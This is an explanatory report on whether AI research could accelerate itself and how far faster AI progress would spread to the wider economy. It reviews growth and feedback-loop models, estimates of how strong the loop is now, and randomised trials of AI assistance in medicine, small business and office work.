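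However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a finding that better training methods have helped large models more than small ones. In the main phase of training, the gains were about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If methods help only when there is enough compute, a company that stopped buying chips would soon run out of useful improvements. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train large models, the paper adds, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for different ones.

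Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on compute and wages were poor. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's argument that labour and compute are probably complements, as inputs are in much of the economy, so an acceleration would last only until compute ran short. Epoch conceded that nobody had a good estimate of when that would happen. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, most participants agree that the two are complements but disagree about how strongly. It also objects that the formula describes a single moment, when the question is how the loop develops over time.

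Even the intermediate case, with σ at 1, makes a large difference to r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill use annual growth rates at the companies of about 3.7-fold for compute, 2.3-fold for researchers and threefold for software. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software, so r is just below 1. With compute fixed, extra AI researchers contribute only through the remaining third, so the loop would speed up only if r were above 3, far above this estimate. Eth and Davidson also lower r when hardware is fixed, but they halve it and start from a higher figure.

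These calculations all assume that a company stops adding chips when AI takes over its research. This simplifies the math and isolates the effect of the software loop. But companies would probably keep buying chips, which would make an acceleration more likely than these results suggest.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

A better training method helps with research only after someone has used it to train a model, and the largest training runs take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. After a 30-fold gain, for example, it could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

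Ord thinks this delay matters more than most models allow. If every round takes six months, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the improvement in each round. A mathematical explosion therefore requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero. Growth of this kind ends once a company can no longer shorten the rounds because of the time needed to train or test a model.

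He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. This would happen if the growth rate of S rose with the logarithm of S, for instance because each AI researcher benefited slightly from having more colleagues. The usual equation excludes this case because it allows only powers of S. For a government with a few years to prepare, which of these curves growth follows may matter less than how steep the curve is over the next few rounds.

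Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay in its model. Burtsev calculates a reproduction number, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It is the extra research productivity that an improvement generates, after losses such as failed tests and slow human review, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round. At 1.2, the improvement can grow by at most 20 per cent per round, so a company with six-month rounds would need about two years to double it, however many chips the company bought.

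Burtsev also finds that rapid progress is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In his model, more money, chips and staff speed up development without changing the reproduction number. Conversely, a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may be too slow to distinguish from ordinary growth.

### Loops through capability and money

Cunningham, an economist at the evaluation group METR, and his co-authors draw these quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency, AI capability and compute, as points in a diagram. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first quantity helps produce the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3 per cent, the elasticity of the whole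 path is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path that leads from efficiency back to new improvements in efficiency, then add the products. If the sum exceeds 1, progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The equation for S is a special case in which the direct effect of past improvements on the search for new ones contributes 1 − β to the sum and AI research contributes λ. With β = 0.5, the sum is 1.1 if λ = 0.6 and 0.85 if λ = 0.35. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one low elasticity weakens its whole path, so a shortage of people, data or compute can stop a loop.

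The diagram also shows how AI research could speed up while most other uses of AI do not. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, the skills that improve AI training, from broad capability, the skills that matter for the rest of the economy. For AI research to speed up, only narrow capability has to feed back into it. AI might become extraordinarily good at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, but improve much less at running a hospital department. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though discoveries made along the way could spread to other uses.

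Even within AI research, some parts will benefit before others. Suppose that two processes each take half of the compute used in training. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further work on that process can save almost nothing more. Some processes also have a limit. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the next part.

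Easy gains can run out quickly, as a trial with a small language model suggests. METR researchers measured the cost of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each one per cent gain. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. The trial covers one task and the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about later models.

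In the longest loops, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make the AI better. With these loops included, the whole system can accelerate even if the core research loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the economic loops are slower. These loops also depend on things that no algorithm can speed up, such as permission for a data centre. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

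### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate where AI development stands by multiplying three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Each unit of growth in efficiency (a factor of about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

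They therefore calculate how large the last number would have to be. The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research productivity. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If switching to the newer model raised the company's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent, the loop would sustain itself.

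The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that its newest model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

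Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In a 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is the threshold, he puts it between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas the 9 per cent figure corresponds to almost 0.6. He doubts there will be a runaway loop without a major new idea, but he still expects very fast progress, and superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics where machines can check their own answers.

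The choice of survey and the share of AI research assumed to be labour can explain most of the gap between the two estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If engineers work four times as fast but still have to wait for experiments, research speeds up by less than four times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The table applies their formula to each combination of survey and labour share, again spreading the gain over 16 points.

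| Gain in researchers' productivity | Loop must be stronger by, if labour is all of research | If labour is a third of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 times | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 times | 22 times |

Naam's range fits the right-hand column for gains of two to four times. That column is more realistic because AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

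A second method gives a similar result. Older estimates imply that one more index point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 35 per cent more copies of the same model. How much that adds to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI, which no company publishes. If the share were a tenth, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop would again be 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. On the most favourable estimates, the share would have to be about half.

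That share is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth is the strongest objection to reading Naam's figure as a forecast. Recent change is also hard to see in an average since February 2025. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added 19 per cent. That is above the threshold if labour is all of research, but well below it if labour is a third. A shortfall of 5 to 10 times would also disappear in two to three and a half years if the strength of the loop doubled every year.

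The threshold of 15 per cent is uncertain too. A more recent estimate puts algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold a year, the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent. On Anthropic's figures, the loop would then already sustain itself if labour were the only input to research. But tenfold improvement would by itself add about 15 points a year to the index, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of 16 points in well over a year, when companies were also training on more compute. If research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's report suggests, the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

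Naam supports his calculation with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without help, its models completed 86 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded four times out of five stayed at about 15 minutes from January to July 2026. He concludes that AI is far from doing research by itself. This is a fair reading, but the loop does not require full autonomy. A researcher who has to correct one task in seven may still get much more done. The lack of change could also mean that people gave the models harder work as the models improved.

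In his introduction to the post, Smith called himself agnostic. He thought Naam's case was clear but rested on many assumptions, and that AI would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an explosion. A loop below the threshold still adds to the progress that comes from people and chips. In the simplest version of the model, where each gain feeds back through the loop repeatedly, a loop at 0.2 of the threshold adds a quarter of the original gain, and one at 0.6 adds 1.5 times the original gain.

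Figures from a single company may also understate the strength of the loop. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold together even if none does alone, because they copy one another's methods and use one another's tools. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also generates an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, their combined number is 1.1, and small improvements grow as they pass back and forth.

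## Models of the spread to other technologies and to economic growth

Recursive self-improvement inside AI companies would produce better software. But a new medicine or power station also takes experiments, materials, permits and construction, which faster thinking alone doesn't speed up. Economists who model AI's effect on growth disagree mainly about how much this slower work holds back the rest, and how much of it machines will eventually do.

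### The slowest step

Suppose AI does a share s of a project k times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as it always has. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80 per cent of a project's work 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208 of the original time, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. A faster AI would hardly help, because the remaining 20 per cent would limit the speed-up to 5 times even if the AI were infinitely fast. Halving that slow part would help far more, since it would raise the limit to 10 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that estimates in the debate about AI can differ by a factor of ten depending only on the size of the slow share.

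Suppose a drug needs ten years of development, six of them in clinical trials. If AI makes the other four years of work ten times faster, the drug arrives after 6.4 years. That is a useful gain, but the whole process is only about 1.6 times faster, and an infinitely fast AI would save less than five months more. If better measurements also cut the trials to three years, the total with the tenfold speed-up would fall to 3.4 years.

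The formula describes how long one drug takes, not how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all, ten times as many new drugs would reach patients each year, although each would still take 6.4 years. Hospitals would need far more trial patients and money to run those tests. If the number of trials stayed the same, AI would have to reduce failures to increase the number of new drugs. Raising the success rate from one drug in ten to three in ten would triple that number.

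### Faster research on a fixed budget

A laboratory can also move money from steps that have become cheap to steps that are still expensive. Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates the benefit in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his main example, a third of the research budget goes to equipment, materials and buildings, and the rest to people. If the equipment, materials and buildings became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. But the laboratory could then spend its whole budget on people, 1.5 times as much as before, so progress would become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

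With s now standing for the share of spending on work that AI makes almost free, the ceiling in this example is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)²

Jones notes that AI will not improve some machines, such as microscopes and centrifuges. If it therefore does only half of the work in the equipment group, s is a sixth and the ceiling is 1.44. If it does all of that work and half of the researchers' work, s is two thirds and the ceiling is 9. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

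*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that AI would bring a century of progress in less than ten years. According to the formula, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do, at almost no cost, the work that accounts for 68 per cent of research spending. AI could easily exceed that share in mathematics and software design, but might not reach it in drug development and particle physics. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of drug design enormously faster but did little to speed up the whole process.

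The 68 per cent figure depends on how badly a slow step holds back the others. Jones bases his assumption about this partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people with each other, not with machines. If the bottlenecks are somewhat weaker, so that the formula has a cube instead of the square, 54 per cent is enough.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that AI would shrink the slow part as well. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says they would be limited by the pace at which cells and animals grow, a lack of data on some questions, systems too chaotic to predict, people's laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects the AI to find ways round many of these limits in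 time, for example by inventing better laboratory methods. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because drugs are weak, and a small benefit takes many patients and a long time to detect. A drug with a dramatic effect can be shown to work sooner. This is a good reason to think the six years in the example could be shortened, though it applies better to a drug that shrinks tumours within weeks than to one meant to prevent dementia 20 years later. It also holds only if AI finds drugs with large effects, which depends on biology as well as intelligence.

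### Weak links in the economy

The same problem arises across a whole economy. As farms and factories became more productive, their goods got cheaper and their share of the economy shrank, while services that improved more slowly took up a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the idea to AI and concludes that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The paper notes that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have gained only modestly in efficiency because thermodynamics limits them. Economic growth has not accelerated since then.

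Aghion and colleagues also show when growth would explode. It would not if machines cannot do some essential tasks. If machines can do every task, including research, income can in theory become infinite in finite time. Even then, growth might slow because new ideas get harder to find. They write that an AI might be better than any person at finding ideas without changing which ideas there are to find.

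Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. (This is Charles Jones, whose growth equation others have applied to AI software.) They first suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share s of national income, and that nothing else changes. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between tasks, income grows by a factor of:

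(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies this to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and to all work that people can do at a computer, which makes up an assumed third.

| Elasticity of substitution | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive computer work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |

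Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so unlimited thinking of this kind would make the country only about a fifth richer. This calculation assumes that the rest of the economy stays the same, but some of the accountants and programmers would take other jobs. If they increased the amount of remaining work done by half, income would rise by about 80% instead.

Whether workers can change jobs matters much more when AI can do nearly everything. Suppose that only 5 per cent of the work still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, infinitely productive machines would raise output 3.6-fold if nobody changed jobs. If everyone moved into the remaining work and did it equally well, output would rise 72-fold. Over 50 years, that is growth of about 9 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent now. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining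 tasks. A permanent bottleneck can therefore stop growth from accelerating forever and still allow a very large rise in output.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate economic growth over time, with research speeding up as machines take over more of it. In their slow case, machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be without the acceleration. In their fast case, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

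The simulations start from estimates of how automation affected past growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the United States would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each year. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines in private business have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and the simulations would need a new starting point.

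Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from the optimists' side, discusses a version of the fast case in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. It predicts at least 30 per cent by then, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones imagines. Jones and Tonetti's two cases both extend a past trend, so neither can show whether human-level AI would break it.

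In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software could not make everyone rich, but it could help a criminal break into the financial system, and breaking one essential link is enough to do a lot of damage.

### Growth when AI can replace workers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, ask what would happen if AI could do most or all work. They define explosive growth as world output rising in one year to at least 30 per cent above its previous peak, roughly ten times the usual growth rate. They give three reasons to think this is possible.

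One comes from the same kind of equation as the models of AI research. With a fixed number of chips, the software loop speeds up only if r, the return to research, exceeds 1. An economy can also build more machines, so it needs less from research. Let c be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including AI workers, grows by 1 per cent. Growth then accelerates if:

r + c > 1

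A leading estimate of r for the American economy is 0.32, far below what the software loop would need. But here c only has to exceed 0.68 for the sum of r and c to exceed 1. Today c is around 0.4 because a machine usually needs a worker, so the sum is only about 0.72. If AI could do the worker's job too, doubling the number of machines would nearly double output, and c would approach 1.

Growth could also explode without any new ideas, because firms could produce AI workers much faster than people raise children. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If an AI worker at that price did as much as an average American worker, output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year once the economy invested about 20 per cent of its income, a normal rate in rich countries. The estimate assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the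 brain, whose computing power is a guess. At $50,000 per AI worker, the economy would have to invest 46 per cent of its income for the same growth.

Their last reason is that if AI took over a large part of the economy's work within a few years, growth could pass 30 per cent for a while, even if it later returned to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend, and people's preference for things made by people. They find several of these credible but none decisive. People who argue from physical limits, for example, rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. In 2023 they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in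 that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

They disagree with Jones and Tonetti less than the papers' titles suggest. Growth explodes in both models if machines can do every essential task, but in Jones and Tonetti's it doesn't if people still have to do a few of them. The main disagreement is about how likely machines are to do those last tasks, many of which are physical, and how soon.

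### From thinking to making

Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves itself without limit but can only think. Because building, moving and repairing things are essential to production, such an AI would do little to raise output directly, but it could raise it a great deal by designing much better machines for the physical work. That would require robots that can work outside a carefully arranged factory, and then factories to make them in large numbers.

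Once robots can build robots, factories and power supplies, they can multiply like money in a savings account. In an economy run entirely by machines, growth would be:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − wear

Jones and Tonetti assume that America's buildings and equipment are worth 2.5 times its annual output, so each dollar of this capital corresponds to 40 cents of output a year. They also assume that 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year. The table starts from these figures, but machines that also had to do all the human work might produce more or less than 40 cents per dollar.

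| Annual output per dollar of machines | Growth if the economy invests 20% | Growth if it invests 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | 3% | 15% |
| $1 | 15% | 45% |
| $2 | 35% | 95% |

Full automation would therefore not guarantee explosive growth. With 40 cents of output per dollar of machines and normal investment, the robots would expand the economy by about 3 per cent a year. Explosive growth would require either much more productive machines, which AI research might make possible, or owners who reinvest most of what the machines produce. It would also depend on how long the machines last. If they all lost 30 per cent of their value a year, as AI chips do by one estimate, an economy with $1 of output per dollar of machines and 20 per cent investment would shrink.

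Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation puts the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, not including a robot body. If adding a robot raised the total to $50,000, rich countries would have to more than double their rate of investment to reach explosive growth. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, since robots would eventually do most of the work of building them. Land, ores and sites for power stations would still be limited, and their prices would rise as robots got cheaper.

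Some of the gains would come before robots can do everything. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, describes an intermediate loop in which AI designs better chips, which then run more AI. This loop needs progress in one industry, whereas a loop that runs through mines, power stations and chip factories needs progress in most of those industries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a burst of industrial expansion to follow the acceleration in research, so growth in output would lag behind growth in knowledge.

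### Ordinary work or research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett predict that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, and that it will take over much of this work before it can replace researchers. Growth could still become ten times as fast as today. Their position falls between the assistant outcome, in which little accelerates, and the view that research will lead the acceleration.

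Output per hour worked in the United States has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988. Erdil and Barnett attribute only 0.4 percentage points of this, about a fifth, to public and private research. Roughly half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing know-how. They also find that research jobs are harder to automate than they seem. Of 14 tasks that an official survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that AI could do only six by reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 tasks could do most other jobs too.

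Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at 0.6, about five times the figure for research. The comparison is sound for labour and research as a whole, but it does not show where the next AI worker would raise output most. By their figures, the country spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI workers equivalent to 1 per cent of research labour are equivalent to 0.05 per cent of all labour. They would raise output by about 0.03 per cent in ordinary jobs, but eventually by up to 0.12 per cent in research.

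The first AI workers might do more good in research than in ordinary work, and Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their better argument is that most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the company that made it, while a company that automates its accounts department keeps the savings. AI developers therefore have a commercial reason to sell AI for ordinary work first.

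AI research may be an exception. The Forum post points out that AI researchers earn very high salaries, their work is lightly regulated, and their employers understand it better than any other job and have records of it to train on. Research also tolerates failure in a way that surgery cannot, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. These are good reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early, though they apply less to medical science, where testing a bad idea can take months in the laboratory. The post also argues that governments will care more about military and industrial strength than about total output, and may therefore direct AI towards research.

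The disagreement is about which effects of AI will come first, not how capable it will become. In a LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its two authors expected AI to match or surpass people at virtually everything in the long run. If Erdil and Barnett are right that broad automation comes first, waves of job losses would precede any great acceleration in science and give the public plenty of warning. If AI research comes first, the largest changes could begin inside a few companies while most workplaces change little.

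### The pace of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because factory owners had to do more than swap the steam engine for an electric motor. To benefit, they had to redesign the building, reorganise the work and retrain their workers.

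Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and transport regulators want evidence from real use before they trust a new system, and collecting it takes time. Self-driving cars, for example, had to cover many miles on public roads before companies could offer rides without a safety driver.

How fast a technology spreads also determines whether it causes explosive growth. If AI makes the world ten times richer over 40 years, growth averages about 6 per cent a year. Over 20 years, it averages about 12 per cent. It exceeds 30 per cent only if the change takes less than nine years. Two people could therefore agree about AI's eventual effect on the economy and still disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

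A serious objection to the comparison with electricity is that human-level AI could do much of the adapting itself. Unlike an electric motor, an AI worker could plan a factory's new layout, write the training material and answer questions at any hour. Entrepreneurs could also start firms, staffed mostly by AI, that would have no old habits to change and could take customers from slower rivals. The objection is weaker where a new firm needs a licence, a building or the trust of its customers.

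Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold AI back for long, because governments would have to coordinate worldwide and resist strong temptations to defect. Their argument is more convincing for a ban on developing AI than for rules on its use. The review boards that slowed Sijbrandij's treatment needed no international agreement, and each country could legally require doctors, judges or teachers to be human. A country that did so would grow more slowly than its neighbours, but voters might accept that.

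Slow investment is a smaller obstacle. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of a few years in building up the AI workforce reduce growth only slightly. *GATE* (2025), a larger model from Epoch AI, also includes the cost of adjusting investment quickly, and lets users change the assumptions to see how growth responds. But delays in receiving chips are easier to model than a hospital's reluctance to change how it works.

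Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies least to AI companies, which build the tools they use and can change their procedures without waiting for a regulator. Their research could speed up while banks and hospitals adopt AI over decades. The rest of society would then have to respond to new technologies at its old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

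## Experiments on what people gain from AI help

Someone with an expert-level assistant will not necessarily get expert-level results, because they still have to ask the right questions, recognise a good answer and act on it. Researchers measure how well people do this in randomised trials, which assign people at random to work with or without AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike apart from their access to AI, so any clear difference in their results must be due to AI. Most trials so far used models from 2023 to 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of autumn 2026.

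### Doctors and patients

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through written descriptions of complex cases. One group could use GPT-4, released in 2023, as well as the usual reference sources, while the other had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used AI gave the GPT-4 group a median score of 76 per cent and the other group 74 per cent. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. GPT-4 may therefore have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

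GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on the same cases alone. The doctors gained almost nothing from using it, even though it was better at this task than they were. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of these explanations. The model had an advantage it would lack in a clinic, because someone had already examined the patients and written down the relevant facts.

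*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes two later trials with more favourable results. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer over them. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone in either trial.

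Treating real patients is a harder test of AI help than answering written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. About half of the 103 clinical officers who treated them had an AI tool that read their notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). The medical news service epocrates reports that reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

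If the groups were about equal in size, treatment failed for only about 100 patients in each, so the trial could have missed a real reduction of up to a fifth. Many patients in primary care recover even when the treatment isn't ideal, though a few would benefit greatly from a better diagnosis. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public that the tool helped her identify an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it. The trial is better evidence about patients' health over two weeks, but it was too short and too small to measure how often rare catches like Njeri's change patients' lives.

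*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that patients who consult a chatbot directly may also not know which details would help explain their symptoms. A doctor would ask for those details, and an AI system can too. Google tested this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which invited 5,960 American adults to use one of three chatbots to prepare for a medical appointment. One chatbot had minimal instructions, and the other two led the patient through the preparation step by step. Clinicians judged the step-by-step conversations more thorough and about as safe, and the patients who had them more often felt prepared. The trial had no group without AI and did not track what happened at the appointments. Still, it suggests that developers can remove part of the difficulty by building assistants that ask better questions,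 even if users never learn to volunteer the useful details.

### Advice for businesses and households

An early trial of AI business advice had very uneven results. Between May and November 2023, researchers gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya access over WhatsApp to an adviser based on GPT-4. The researchers' own account, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenues and profits. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, found that businesses doing well before the trial improved by just over 15 per cent, while those doing badly did about 8 per cent worse.

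If the businesses had been split evenly between the two categories, these figures would give an average gain of about 3.5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no effect in a trial of this size. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference in results came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. A struggling café owner who follows a sensible-sounding tip to cut prices could lose money on every cup, while a better manager might ignore that tip and use another. An AI adviser can therefore widen the gap between two competitors who both use it. It is uncertain how far this applies to newer models, which can examine a firm's accounts and do some of the work themselves.

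*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a more recent trial of whether people act on financial advice from AI. The trial surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. One group had up to five minutes to discuss inflation with an AI assistant, a second got figures on past inflation, a third got both, and a fourth got neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally told them to spend less. Its advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their plans and their actual spending.

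However, the conversation did little to improve their understanding of economics or reduce their uncertainty about inflation. A household can benefit from good advice without understanding it, as most people do when they take a doctor's prescription. But someone who doesn't understand the advice is less likely to notice when it is wrong for them. Advice to spend less, for example, would suit a family with high-interest debt better than one that needs to replace a failing car before prices rise.

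### Office work with better and worse models

If people gained as much from each new model as its test scores suggest, their work should improve quickly as the models do. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested this with more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts. They did tasks from their own field, such as evaluating a supplier's contract, and the tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others each got one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Reviewers with experience in the same field graded the results from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay.

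Access to AI raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Including bonuses, participants with AI earned $1.79 a minute, compared with 73 cents for those without. Using a newer model brought a smaller additional gain, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8 per cent. At that rate, a task that takes 20 minutes with one year's model would still take about 9 minutes with a model released ten years later. Merali estimates that continued progress of this kind could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over a decade, which would fit the assistant outcome well.

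The quality of the assisted work did not improve with better models, even though models trained with more compute produced better work by themselves. Merali suggests that people stop once the work meets their own standard. But many had a strong reason to aim higher, because a grade of 5 earned a bonus and the average was well below that. Some may have been unable to tell that a better answer was available, or may have made a good draft worse by editing it.

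AI helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Earnings on these tasks rose by 34 cents a minute with AI, which could be due to chance, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing tasks. Participants used a chat window and had to carry out most of the steps themselves. An agent that can operate the software might do much better, so this result may be out of date.

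### Novices in the laboratory

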